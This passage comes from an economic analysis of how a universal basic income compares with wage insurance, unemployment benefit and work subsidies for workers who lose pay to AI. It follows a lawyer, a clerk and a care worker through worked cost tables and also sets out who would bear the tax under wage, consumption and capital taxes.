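| Household with no other income | UBI | Poverty guideline | UBI as a share of the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adult | $12,000 | $15,960 | 75% |
| One adult, two children | $12,000 | $27,320 | 44% |
| Two adults | $24,000 | $21,640 | 111% |
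| Two adults, two children | $24,000 | $33,000 | 73% |

So $12,000 per adult would not by itself lift most of these households to the poverty guideline. If children received the full amount as well, a single parent with two children would have $36,000 and a couple with two children $48,000, both well above the guideline. A single person without children would still have only $12,000, which is below it.

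### A payment large enough to halve the lawyer's loss

The UBI would have to be $35,000 a year to replace half of the lawyer's $70,000 loss. The clerk would then receive seven times the pay they lost, and the care worker's income would almost double to $71,000. The lawyer would have $145,000 and the clerk $75,000.

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that paying each American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion a year. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. At the same rate, paying each American $35,000 would cost about $12 trillion. These are gross costs, and much of the money would return as tax, but the lawyer would be among those paying it.

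Replacing lost pay is far cheaper with payments tied to the loss than with equal payments. Paying the lawyer and the clerk half of what they lost would cost $37,500 a year, while equal payments of $35,000 to all three people would cost $105,000. The difference is larger when a smaller share of people have lost pay. In a town of 1,000 adults with ten such lawyers, halving the lawyers' losses would cost $350,000 a year through payments tied to the loss and $35 million through a UBI.

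### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one part of the difference. The United States ran a small scheme of this kind within Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers aged 50 or over could claim

yearly payment = 0.5 × (old pay − new pay)

for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 in total. They qualified only if the new job paid $50,000 or less. The programme lapsed in 2022.

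If those rules had covered AI, a clerk over 50 who lost a $45,000 job and found one at $40,000 would have received $2,500 a year. The lawyer on $110,000 would have received nothing. Even a lawyer whose pay fell to $50,000 would have reached the $10,000 limit within weeks, and that is less than 4% of the $260,000 lost over the two years.

The best evidence on the scheme comes from *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024). The researchers followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and compared those who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with those who lost them just before. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which lowers employment. To remove that effect, the researchers subtracted the difference in outcomes between the same two age groups among workers whose firms had unsuccessfully applied for trade assistance.

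Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. The effect faded to zero after four years, but by then they had earned over $18,000 more than workers just under the age limit, who earned $68,630. That gain excludes the insurance payments and came mostly from returning to work about three months sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that the payments led people to accept lower wages or worse employers, which is one worry about wage insurance. The extra tax revenue and the savings on unemployment benefit were larger than the payments.

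This is hard to reconcile with Solon and Gramm's view that earlier efforts to cushion such transitions did little for the people making them. But the lawyer's case is very different, since the workers just under the age limit earned an average of about $17,000 a year over the four years, including time without a job. The effects did not vary with education, which is mildly encouraging. Scale is a bigger concern, because fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible. If millions were, some would get jobs that other people would otherwise have had, and the scheme might no longer pay for itself.

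Small details of the rules can also keep take-up low. Canada tested a more generous version that paid 75% of the difference for two years, but workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few managed it. Germany paid 50% in the first year and 30% in the second, but required people to apply before starting the new job. Few used that scheme either.

A version for professionals would need much higher limits on both payments and new pay. Without any limits, it would pay the lawyer $35,000 a year, nearly as much as the care worker earns. Dynan and colleagues point to the unfairness of paying two people on the same wage different amounts because one used to earn more. They suggest funding the scheme as social insurance, through workers' contributions. This would answer much of the objection if contributions rose with pay, because the lawyer would have paid for the larger cover. Private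 insurers are unlikely to offer such cover, since the people who expected to lose their jobs would be the keenest to buy it.

The two-year limit matters as much as the cap. An uncapped scheme would pay the lawyer $70,000 over two years and then stop. A UBI of $12,000 a year would have paid more than that in total before the end of the sixth year. If the lawyer stayed on $110,000 for 15 years, the total loss would be $1.05 million, of which the wage insurance would replace 7% and the UBI 17%. Two years of support makes sense for people who are on their way back to their old pay, but it does much less for someone whose skill has permanently lost its value.

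A government would also have to decide whether to cover only people displaced by AI, and the history of Trade Adjustment Assistance suggests that it shouldn't. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recounts that officials approved none of the 26 applications in the programme's first six years. The approval rate reached 81% in 1980, then dropped below 15% in the next two years after the Reagan administration took a harder line. Officials would find it harder to trace a lay-off to AI than to imports. Employers blamed AI for 40% of the job cuts they announced in May 2026, but firms have an incentive to blame it for ordinary cost-cutting. Dynan and colleagues suggest that policymakers could cover everyone who is laid off, or rely on signs of structural change such as shrinking employment in an occupation.

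### Longer and higher unemployment benefit

Unemployment insurance pays people between jobs. In the United States, claimants must have lost their job through no fault of their own, have earned enough over roughly the previous year and be looking for work. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* describes how the amount and duration of benefits vary by state. Florida and Arizona replace less than 15% of average weekly wages, while proposals for a national standard range from 50% to 75%. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12.

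At a 50% rate with no cap, the lawyer would receive $45,000 during six months without work, compared with $6,000 from the UBI. With a cap of $500 a week, the lawyer would receive $13,000, or 14% of the $90,000 lost. Reform would therefore help well-paid workers only if it raised the cap as well as the rate.

The usual objection to better unemployment benefits is that they keep people out of work. Equitable Growth cites Californian records from 2000 to 2020 that show little such effect, and reports that North Carolina's 2013 cuts were followed by lower wages and jobs that suited people less well. Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that people search harder and accept lower pay as their benefits run out. These findings are compatible, because people can search less urgently and still end up in a better job. Low take-up may be a bigger problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported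 in 2022 that almost three quarters of unemployed people who might have qualified for benefits had not applied.

The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) proposes a separate programme for people who are still out of work when ordinary unemployment benefits end. Claimants would first have to search for a job with a counsellor's help. They could then choose help with moving, money and mentoring to start a business, training, or possibly a public job. Most Americans of working age get their health insurance through an employer, so she would also enrol people in Medicaid, the public insurance programme, when they claimed unemployment benefit. A $12,000 UBI would do little for a family that had to buy its own health insurance.

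Edwards thinks fears of permanent joblessness are exaggerated, since half of unemployed people find work within three months. But that figure doesn't measure what the new jobs pay. A lawyer who found a job at $110,000 in the second month would count as a success by that measure, and the benefit would stop. *AI anxiety won't be eased by universal basic income* (Edwards, 2026) addresses the drop in pay and calls a UBI "profoundly inadequate". The top tenth of US workers earn about $250,000 on average and the rest about $45,000, and people who fall from the first group to the second also lose benefits and a predictable income. Edwards proposes improving the jobs they would fall into, through stronger unions, paid leave and free childcare. A UBI would provide some predictability, since the same amount arrives every month, but it would replace only 6% of the $205,000 gap between the two averages.

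Other plans would combine the two kinds of insurance. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* calls for a national minimum benefit, wider eligibility, longer payments when lay-offs rise sharply, and federal wage insurance for mid- and late-career workers. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the pace and scale of job losses is no reason to wait. However, a benefit that expands when lay-offs rise would do little about the fall in hiring of young people, which is the clearest change so far.

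### Paying people to work

In a primer on public finance, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood recommend a large UBI for a future with transformative AI in which human labour earns almost nothing. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, replies that a UBI is the only way to redistribute income in their model, so the model cannot show that a UBI beats the alternatives. He would consider "large negative tax rates" on work, meaning that the government would add to earnings instead of taxing them, funded by taxes on consumption.

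With a tax rate of −50%, someone who earned $30,000 as a tutor would receive another $15,000. If the lawyer could find no legal work and tutored instead, they would have $45,000 in total, compared with $42,000 if they earned the same wage and received a $12,000 UBI. Neither payment depends on what the lawyer used to earn, so subsidised work is no better than a UBI at restoring a lost salary. The argument for subsidising work is that people keep working, which did more for the Rohingya refugees' wellbeing than cash did.

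Eligibility would be simple, because anyone with earnings would qualify. The subsidy would reach graduates who ended up working in shops and freelancers whose rates had fallen, both of whom wage insurance would miss. The subsidy would not help people who cannot work or who do unpaid work looking after relatives.

Weinzierl also wants to support tasks that pay nothing today but matter to the people who do them. A percentage subsidy adds nothing to an unpaid task, so the government would have to set an hourly rate and decide which tasks counted. The scheme would then be close to public employment. If AI could do almost any job for less, wages for ordinary jobs would also be so low that the subsidy would supply most of a worker's income, which would make it effectively a basic income with a work requirement.

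Past programmes give some support for subsidies today. Hyman and colleagues describe Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project, which paid single parents on welfare half the difference between their earnings and a fixed target if they found full-time work within a year. It raised employment and earnings and paid for itself. The main American precedent for public jobs is the 1930s, when federal programmes employed millions of people. Dynan and colleagues doubt that construction could employ as many now, because it needs more skill and equipment than it did then. They think care for children and older people is more promising.

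None of this tests subsidies for former professionals in an economy that hardly needs labour. Weinzierl calls his doubts about a UBI an intuition, and accepts that the effects of a large, permanent one may remain unknown until a country tries it. Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, argues in *On AI* (Sperling 2026) that the goal should be full employment, and that Silicon Valley promoted the UBI as a way to live with permanent joblessness when it should have tried to prevent it.

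### Losses that no agency can verify

Defenders of a UBI reply that all insurance depends on someone recognising the loss. BIEN (2026) gives the examples of a designer who loses contracts without becoming unemployed and a junior lawyer whom no firm hires. Under a targeted scheme, they would spend years trying to prove their losses, while under a UBI they would already be receiving payments. On this view, a UBI provides a minimum income and was never meant to match anyone's old salary.

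The argument for a UBI is strongest for the graduate. Suppose she would have earned $80,000 as a programmer but works in a shop for $35,000. She loses $45,000 a year, but she has no payslip to prove it. An agency could use the average pay of earlier graduates in her subject as a baseline, but it would also pay people who would never have become programmers. Unemployment insurance excludes her if she has no earnings record. The UBI replaces 27% of her loss without requiring her to prove it.

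If the freelancer's rates fall by 30% and her income drops from $70,000 to $49,000, the UBI replaces 57% of the loss. Her tax returns would show the fall, but not whether she was paid less for each job or chose to do fewer jobs, so an insurer that covered the whole fall would reward people for taking time off. According to AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss*, many freelancers also don't pay into existing schemes and can't expect anything from them. A government could require contributions and insure part of the fall in income, averaged over several years, but it would still pay some people who had only worked less.

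The argument is weak for an employee who is laid off and rehired, because payroll records show both the old wage and the new one. BIEN is right that a test for "AI victims" would be slow and unfair, but wage insurance that covers every lay-off doesn't require one.

A small American pilot called the AI Dividend tries to select such people. Two non-profits planned to pay $1,000 a month for a year to 25 to 50 workers who had lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI. Their initial $300,000 was enough for 25. The non-profits can use their judgment to choose 25 recipients, but a government with millions of applicants would need rules that stand up to appeal.

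### Which design pays whom

The table compares what each design would pay in the first year. The old US wage insurance follows the rules described above, but is extended to cover AI and applied to workers over 50. The uncapped version gives anyone who is laid off and takes a lower-paid job half the difference in pay. The unemployment benefit replaces half of previous pay for 26 weeks, also without a cap.

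| Case | UBI | Old US wage insurance | Uncapped wage insurance | Unemployment benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, laid off and rehired at once on $110,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $35,000 | $0 |
| Lawyer, same job with pay cut to $110,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Lawyer, laid off with no work all year | $12,000 | $0 | $0 | $45,000 |
| Clerk, laid off and rehired at once on $40,000 | $12,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $0 |
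| Graduate, never hired as a programmer | $12,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Freelancer, rates down 30% | $12,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Care worker, no loss | $12,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Insurance does better than a UBI for experienced employees who lose a well-paid job and can recover within a few years. It pays them more when they need it most, at a small fraction of the cost. A UBI does better for losses that are small, permanent or that an agency can't detect, which describes most of the losses researchers have found so far. Anthropic's policy framework leaves basic income until unemployment is unprecedented, but the graduate and the freelancer need something other than insurance even when unemployment is low.

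If well-paid work disappeared for good, insurance would fail the lawyer too, because unemployment benefit would run out and wage insurance would pay nothing without a new job. The choice would then be between a UBI and subsidised work. Subsidised work seems better for people who want a job, if the government can find tasks worth doing, but people who cannot work would still need an income.

Until then, a government could combine a UBI with wage insurance. If the insurance covered half of the lawyer's remaining loss after the UBI, the two would together pay $41,000 a year. That would replace 59% of the loss for the two years the insurance lasted. After that, the UBI alone would replace 17%.

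## Who would pay under today's taxes

So far, the example has left out who pays for the $12,000 a year that the lawyer, the clerk and the care worker receive. If a tax on their own pay has to fund it, the lawyer, who lost the most to AI, pays for the other two.

### Gross cost, net cost and the break-even income

The gross cost of a UBI is the total of all the payments, which for these three workers is $36,000. The net cost is the money that moves from some people to others once each person's payment is set against the tax that funds it. Suppose everyone receives *b* and pays a flat tax at rate *t* on earnings of *y*. Then

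net gain = *b* − *t* × *y*

A worker breaks even at earnings of *b*/*t*, and anyone who earns more is a net payer. If the tax raises exactly enough to fund the payments, *t* equals *b* divided by average earnings, so a worker with average earnings breaks even.

After AI, the three workers earn $62,000 on average, so the rate is 12,000/62,000, or 19.4%. The table rounds to the nearest $100 and leaves out the taxes they already pay.

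| Worker | New pay | Tax | UBI minus tax | Income after both | Change since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $110,000 | $21,300 | −$9,300 | $100,700 | −$79,300 |
| Clerk | $40,000 | $7,700 | +$4,300 | $44,300 | −$700 |
| Care worker | $36,000 | $7,000 | +$5,000 | $41,000 | +$9,000 |

Only $9,300 of the $36,000 is a net transfer between people, and the lawyer pays all of it, which raises the lawyer's loss from $70,000 to $79,300. The clerk gets back 85% of the lost pay. A lawyer whose pay had dropped to $50,000 would earn less than the average and gain about $2,300 at the same tax rate, less than 2% of a $130,000 loss. Only someone with no earnings keeps the full $12,000.

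A matching negative income tax would leave all three workers with the same incomes, an equivalence that Hoynes and Rothstein also note in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries* (2019). But a finance minister could say that the UBI costs $36,000 and the negative income tax only the $9,300 that changes hands.

Supporters of a UBI therefore object when critics quote the gross figure. *The Cost of Basic Income* (2017) argues that most published costs are greatly exaggerated because they are gross costs. In its scheme, each adult receives $12,000 and each child $6,000, and the tax takes 50 cents of every dollar earned. A single adult stops gaining at $24,000 of earnings, and a couple with two children at $72,000. Net cost is the right measure of who gains and who loses, but gross cost still matters because it determines the tax rate. The clerk is a net recipient but still gives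 up 19.4 cents of every extra dollar earned, on top of existing taxes.

The lawyer would do a little better if the UBI had existed before AI arrived. The three workers earned $85,700 on average then, so a 14% tax would have funded the UBI, and the lawyer would have paid a net $13,200. After the pay cut, the lawyer's net payment falls to $9,300, which offsets $3,900 of the lost pay. The clerk and the care worker cover that $3,900 through smaller net gains, because the tax rate has to rise from 14% to 19.4%. When well-paid people earn less, everyone paid less than them gains less from a UBI funded by a tax on earnings, unless other revenue makes up the difference.

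### What it would cost now

The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so paying each of them $12,000 would have a gross cost of about $3.2 trillion a year. A quick way to judge such a figure is

gross cost as a share of GDP = (payment / GDP per person) × share of people who receive it

Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about a tenth of GDP, since GDP is about $90,000 per person and a little under four fifths of the population are adults. Paying the same amount to all of the country's roughly 340 million people, children included, would cost about $4.1 trillion a year.

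Older estimates are lower mainly because there were fewer adults. Hoynes and Rothstein put the cost of $12,000 per adult at $3.0 trillion in 2017, about three quarters of all federal spending that year. Brookings (2019) estimated $2.5 trillion for a payment of $10,000.

*Income Without a Base* (2024), by the think tank Avenir Suisse, puts the gross cost of a UBI in Switzerland at 248 billion francs a year. That is about 30% of Swiss GDP, three times the American share. Avenir Suisse opposes a UBI, but the Swiss share is higher mostly because the payment is larger. The estimate assumes 2,650 francs a month, or 31,800 a year, which is the amount proposed in 2016, adjusted for wage growth.

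### Paying for it by replacing benefits

A government could try to avoid new taxes by abolishing existing benefits and sharing the money equally. Hoynes and Rothstein worked out who would lose from such a change in the United States, using survey data on benefits received in 2016. After adjusting for household size, elderly households received an average of $12,600 per person in cash, food benefits and tax credits. Households with a disabled member received $8,000, households with children $2,200, and all other households $500.

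Equal shares would therefore move money from elderly and disabled people to healthy adults of working age, mostly those without children. They would also move money from lower earners to higher earners. A childless 30-year-old programmer who had lost a job to AI would gain at the expense of people with much less.

Health insurance makes the problem worse. The average household with someone over 65 received $17,400 in Social Security pensions and public health cover worth another $12,900. Hoynes and Rothstein estimate that if a $12,000 UBI replaced all of this, the average older person would lose more than a third of their transfer income, even if they could buy insurance at close to its true cost. If the government kept Social Security and the two public health programmes, ending the other benefits would pay for about a fifth of the UBI, or roughly $2,400 per adult.

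European countries spend more on working-age benefits, but still not enough. OECD (2017) calculated how large a basic income four countries could afford if it replaced most of these benefits and the tax-free allowance, with no other change in the budget. The last two columns show the share of people in working-age households who would cross the poverty line, set at half the median income.

| Country | Monthly payment per adult | Poverty line, single person | Payment as a share of the line | Moved out of poverty | Moved into poverty |
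|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | €527 | €1,074 | 49% | 2% | 3% |
| France | €456 | €909 | 50% | 2% | 5% |
| Italy | €158 | €737 | 21% | 4% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | £230 | £702 | 33% | 2% | 7% |

In the UK, the poverty rate in these households would rise from about 10% to 15%. The amounts are dated because they use 2015 tax and benefit rules, and the calculation assumes that nobody changes how much they work.

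*Mechanics of replacing benefit systems with a basic income* (Browne and Immervoll, 2018), a longer version of the study, explains where the gains and losses come from. The gains go mostly to people on middle incomes, who get little from the present system. Some poor people also gain, because they don't qualify for current benefits or don't claim them. Older workers and early retirees, whose insurance benefits are based on past earnings and are well above the minimum, lose the most.

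A laid-off lawyer in France or Finland is in much the same position as those early retirees, because a flat payment of around €500 a month would replace an unemployment benefit linked to a high salary. A graduate who never got a first job has little unemployment insurance to lose, so they would probably gain.

### The Swiss costing

The Swiss government had to estimate the cost of a much larger payment before a 2016 referendum, in which voters rejected a UBI. The Swiss Federal Council's *Unconditional basic income* explains that the proposal set neither the amount nor the funding, so officials used the campaigners' suggestion of 2,500 francs a month per adult and 625 per child. *Revenu de base inconditionnel* (2016), a factsheet from the federal social insurance office (OFAS), gives the result for the 2012 population.

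| Source of the money | Billion francs a year |
|---|---|
| Earnings, up to 2,500 francs a month per worker | 128 |
| Existing benefits that the UBI would replace | 55 |
| Not covered | 25 |
| Total | 208 |

Unlike a flat tax, the earnings part would take the first 2,500 francs a worker earned each month, and the state would pay the worker 2,500 francs back. Someone earning 6,000 francs would still have 6,000. A worker earning 1,800 would give up all of it and receive 2,500, the same amount they would have after quitting, so a job that paid less than the UBI would add nothing to their income.

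The two sides emphasized different figures. An opponent in parliament told Swissinfo's *A basic income for all* that 208 billion was about 35% of GDP, and called it "flabbergasting". BIEN's *Switzerland universal basic income would cost only 25 billion CHF* (2016) reported that the government had cut its estimate to 25 billion from as much as 154 billion. The cost had not really fallen, because the two estimates differ by almost exactly the 128 billion from earnings, which the lower one counts as already paid for. The 25 billion is still a fair measure of the extra money that would move between people if nobody worked less, since no worker would hand over more than they get back and the 55 billion already goes to benefit recipients.

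Closing the 25 billion gap would have required raising value added tax (VAT) by about eight percentage points, or equivalent spending cuts. The campaigners expected to save 70 billion on benefits and agricultural subsidies, leaving a gap of 2 billion. OFAS expected the gap to widen instead, because some people would stop work or cut their hours.

AI could widen the funding gap much further. Each job paying at least 2,500 francs a month provides 30,000 francs a year in funding. If the job disappears, that funding is lost, but the former worker's UBI must still be paid. If a tenth of the funding from earnings disappeared, the gap would grow from 25 billion to about 38 billion francs, or 12 percentage points of VAT by the government's arithmetic. If all of it disappeared, the gap would be 153 billion. The 55 billion from existing benefits could also fall, because it assumes that the contributions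 funding those benefits, many of them deducted from wages, continue unchanged.

Pay cuts alone would do far less damage. A lawyer whose pay fell from 15,000 francs a month to 9,000 would still pay the 2,500 levy, so the fund would lose nothing. But the levy would cancel out the lawyer's basic income, leaving no net gain, and the lawyer would also pay the higher VAT. The Swiss design can therefore survive a fall in the value of cognitive skill as long as people keep their jobs, but it would not compensate well-paid workers for any of their lost pay.

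### What happens over several generations

Apart from the Swiss warning about lost work, these costings assume that people would not change their behaviour. *Universal Basic Income* (Daruich and Fernández, 2024) uses a model of the American economy in which people can respond to the payment and the tax, and their decisions affect their children.

People in the model become adults at 16 and decide whether to go to college. They then work, save and borrow, and face random changes in their wages, including long spells without work. At 28 each has a child, and over the next 16 years they decide how much to spend on developing the child's skills. At 44 they give the child some money to start adult life, and at 64 they retire. Wages depend on education, skill, age, luck and the total amount of capital in the economy. Daruich and Fernández fitted the model to American data from around 2000 and checked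 that people in it respond to lottery wins and cash transfers roughly as real people do.

Taxes and transfers on earnings follow the equation

income after tax = *λ* × *y*^(1 − *τ*) + *ω*

where *τ* makes the tax progressive, *ω* is a cash payment to everyone and *λ* sets the overall level of tax. The UBI raises *ω* by $8,000 a year in 2000 dollars, about the same as Andrew Yang's $1,000 a month in 2020. To pay for it, the government lowers *λ*, which cuts everyone's after-tax earnings by the same percentage.

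Take-home pay from work would eventually fall by about 54%, even if pay before tax stayed the same. Someone who used to take home $40,000 would keep about $18,500 of it and receive the $8,000 basic income, for a total of $26,500. Anyone who used to take home more than about $14,900 from work would end up with less than before.

The tax rise is much steeper than the 19.4% in the three-worker example, partly because students, retired people and others without earnings also receive the payment. The UBI costs 18% of GDP in the model, and workers receive two thirds of GDP, so the tax on earnings would have to rise by about 27 percentage points even if nobody changed their behavior. It rises by 34.5 points because people do change their behavior. A $12,000 payment would cost only about a tenth of GDP today, so the results overstate the harm it would do.

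In the long run, hours worked fall by 21%, the capital stock by 26% and output by about 20%. People save less partly because the UBI protects them against bad luck. Less capital lowers wages and revenue from capital taxes, so the tax on earnings has to rise again. Income inequality, measured by the variance of the logarithm of after-tax income, falls by half.

### Why later generations lose most

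The payment on its own would be good for children. In an August 2022 manuscript of their paper, whose figures differ slightly from the published ones, Daruich and Fernández give one generation a UBI without taxing anyone for it, and parents spend 6.7% more on their children's skills. When that generation has to pay for its own UBI, parents spend 3.2% less, because they are poorer and because high taxes make skill less rewarding. Both results are consistent with the evidence reviewed by Hoynes and Rothstein that extra family income helps children, since the programmes they reviewed did not require the same families to pay for the benefit.

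With a permanent UBI for everyone, spending on children's skills falls by 11%, parents give their children 31% less money, and 4% fewer people go to college, so each generation starts with less than the one before.

The paper measures welfare by the share of lifetime consumption people would give up to live in the economy without the UBI. In the published version, someone born in the long run, who doesn't yet know whether they will be rich or poor, would give up 21.9%. People who are already adults when the UBI begins would give up 5.9% on average, and only about 27% of them would favour the UBI. The abstract of an early version from 2020 reported gains for older people, so the result for the first generation is less certain than the result for later ones.

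The averages hide large differences by cognitive skill, which matter most for displaced professionals. According to the manuscript, adults in the bottom quarter of cognitive skill gain 1.7%, while those in the top quarter lose 13.2%. People who have just finished college lose 8.0%, compared with 6.4% for people about to decide whether to go, because the graduates have already paid for the degree when the tax reduces what it earns them. These losses are a problem for the view that graduates deserve compensation because they relied on public promises about the value of education.

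Lower investment in skills explains only part of the long-run loss. In the manuscript's model, holding children's skill acquisition fixed, so that parents' spending no longer affects it, reduces the loss from 22.3% to 12.6%. Holding the amount of capital and the interest rate fixed instead reduces the loss to 4.2%, and people who are adults at the start gain 2.4%. Making both changes almost eliminates the loss. Capital would stay fixed if foreign savers replaced all the saving Americans stopped doing. The United States attracts a great deal of foreign capital, so the true loss could lie between 4.2% and 22.3%.

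The outcome also depends heavily on how much people cut their hours. Hoynes and Rothstein estimate that, leaving out the tax, a $12,000 UBI would reduce hours by 1.6% to 3.3%. In the manuscript, hours fall by 9.6% without the tax and by 17.1% when one generation pays for its own UBI. If people respond less to changes in their wages than the main version assumes, the long-run loss drops to 11.7% and the loss for current adults to 2.1%.

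In the model, current adults would gain on average from a UBI only if simpler administration saved nearly a quarter of the cost of all public employees, including teachers and police officers. Later generations would gain on average only if it saved nearly half. Abolishing every federal civilian job would not save enough, although supporters sometimes hope that simpler administration would pay for much of a UBI.

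In the model, a slightly more progressive tax on earnings makes current adults better off, but a UBI of just $100 a year still causes small losses. The losses come from paying everyone the same amount out of taxes on work, so these results are not an argument against redistribution in general.

### If skill itself is worth less

Daruich and Fernández also test a UBI in an economy where automation destroys up to 15% of jobs over 24 years. The average loss for current adults barely changes, at 5.7%, because the payment cushions those who lose their jobs. The loss for later generations grows to 30.7%, because fewer workers have to fund the same payment.

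However, the test assumes that graduates are 58% less likely than other workers to lose their jobs. It also gives graduate labour a larger role in production, so graduate wages rise. These assumptions follow the older view of automation, in which machines replace less educated workers. The paper does not test a case in which cognitive skill earns less.

If skill earned little, it would matter less that parents had stopped paying for it. The version with fixed skills removes nearly half of the long-run loss, which gives a rough idea of how much this could help. But a fall in professional pay would also shrink the earnings that are taxed, as it did for the three workers, so the tax rate would have to rise. People would still save less, so there would probably still be a loss, but it could be much smaller or larger than 22%.

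Economic growth from AI, which the model doesn't include, could change the result more than either effect. If output doubled and the payment stayed the same, the UBI would cost half as large a share of GDP, and the tax rise could be much smaller.

### Models that find gains

The result reverses if a tax on spending pays for the UBI. The table shows average gains and losses from the published paper's appendix, where Daruich and Fernández compare ways to fund the same payment. In the second row, the UBI replaces a small cash transfer that represents existing support for the poor in the model.

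| Policy | Current adults | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
| UBI funded by a tax on earnings | −5.9% | −21.9% |
| The same, but the UBI replaces an existing transfer | −3.0% | −12.3% |
| UBI funded by a consumption tax | +1.6% | +7.2% |
| The same consumption tax, with lower taxes on earnings and no UBI | +2.8% | +14.4% |

The consumption tax has to rise by 38 percentage points in the long run. About 60% of adults would favour this version. A consumption tax discourages saving less, and it also taxes people who are spending wealth they built up earlier. Parents spend more on their children's skills than they would without the UBI, and more people go to college.

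The last row suggests that the gains come from the tax rather than the UBI. Using the same revenue to cut taxes on earnings, instead of funding a UBI, roughly doubles the average gain. But people with little or no pay would get little or nothing from that cut, so someone who cares most about the poorest could reasonably choose the UBI and accept the smaller average gain.

Other economists have found long-run gains from UBIs of a similar size. Daruich and Fernández discuss two such models, by Luduvice and by Conesa, Li and Li, which both use consumption taxes and leave out parents' investment in their children. Guner, Kaygusuz and Ventura find no gain from a UBI, and a gain of only 0.06% from replacing all means-tested benefits with a negative income tax. Ferriere and colleagues find gains from a large universal payment combined with an almost flat income tax, in a model where people live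 forever and do not invest in skills. The results depend heavily on the tax used and on what the model leaves out, so Ventura, whom Blei quotes, goes too far in saying that macroeconomic research shows a UBI to be "generically a bad idea".

Europe may gain less from such a switch. Taxes on goods and services raised 17.6% of American tax revenue in 2018, compared with an average of 32.1% in other OECD countries, so most of those countries already rely on the tax that produces the gains.

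The lawyer would pay slightly less under a consumption tax. If the three workers spend everything they receive, a 19.4% tax added to prices raises the same $36,000. The lawyer has $122,000 to spend, which buys what about $102,200 would have bought before the tax. The lawyer's net contribution is $7,800 instead of $9,300, because all three workers also pay tax when they spend the UBI. A retired lawyer who lives on $80,000 a year of savings would gain the full $12,000 under a tax on earnings, but would be about $2,900 worse off under this consumption tax. Owners of AI companies would also pay the consumption tax, but only when they spend their profits.

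## Who would pay if income moves from workers to owners of capital

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, estimate that capital receives only about a third of output today, which leaves about two thirds for labour. They expect labour's share to fall as AI displaces workers, but they aren't certain, because people may still want some goods and services produced by humans. The shift may already have begun in Europe, where a study cited by Growiec and colleagues found that AI development lowers labour's share of regional income.

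Capital income goes to far fewer people than wages do. Growiec and colleagues also give Gini coefficients of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The coefficient would be 0.9 if a tenth of the population owned all the shares in equal amounts. Stakes in technology start-ups are even more concentrated.

### The lawyer's position when shareholders pay

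The three workers in the running example earned a total of $257,000 before AI and $186,000 afterwards. Suppose the $71,000 they lost becomes profit for a fourth person, a shareholder, and a tax on that profit pays all four people $12,000 each. The table shows how each person's income compares with its pre-AI level. In the first column, as before, only the three workers pay for and receive the UBI.

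| Person | UBI funded by the workers' earnings | UBI funded by the shareholder's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | −$79,300 | −$58,000 |
| Clerk | −$700 | +$7,000 |
| Care worker | +$9,000 | +$16,000 |
| Shareholder | +$71,000 | +$35,000 |

The lawyer is $21,300 better off when the shareholder pays, but the UBI still replaces only 17% of the lost salary. The four payments cost $48,000, or 68% of the extra profit. Even if the government took all $71,000 and shared it equally, each person would get $17,750, about a quarter of the lawyer's loss.

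The lawyer may also own shares through a pension. If the pension fund holds $600,000 and earns 5% a year, a 20% tax on that $30,000 of income would cost $6,000, half of the UBI. Governments could exempt pensions, but they would then need a higher rate on other capital income to raise the same revenue.

### Why wage taxes shrink as the need grows

Korinek and Lockwood, in the primer whose reliance on a UBI Weinzierl questioned, calculate the most that a tax on wages could ever raise. If labour's share of output is *s*, and *ε* measures how strongly people adjust their hours to take-home pay, then

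maximum revenue as a share of output = *s* / (1 + *ε* × *s*)

The tax rate that raises this much is 1 / (1 + *ε* × *s*). Any higher rate would raise less, because the drop in work would outweigh the gain from the higher rate. The table uses an assumed *ε* of 0.5, meaning that a 10% rise in take-home pay leads people to work about 5% more.

| Labour's share of output | Rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, share of output |
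|---|---|---|
| 67% | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 25% | 89% | 22% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

A UBI of $12,000 per adult costs a tenth of GDP today. In the last row, a wage tax could not fund a UBI that cost that share of GDP, even if the government spent nothing on schools, pensions or defence. More people would also depend on the payment because they earned little or nothing.

If output tripled while labour's share fell from 67% to 25%, the ceiling would fall from 50% of output to 22% but would be about a third higher in absolute terms. A payment fixed at $12,000 might then become easier to fund from wages, but recipients would fall steadily further behind the owners of capital unless the payment kept pace with average income, which would make it harder to fund.

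### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still do most of the consuming. They argue that the main tax in this stage should be on consumption, because it can raise money from owners of capital without discouraging investment.

Suppose a 25% tax applies to everything people buy. Someone with $125 can buy $100 of goods today. If they invest the money at 5% for a year, they will have $131.25, enough to buy $105 of goods. Waiting still gets them 5% more goods, whereas a tax on investment income would reduce that gain.

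A steady 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. Workers therefore bear most of the tax while most spending comes out of wages, but as wages shrink, more of it falls on people who spend from wealth, even if the rate stays the same.
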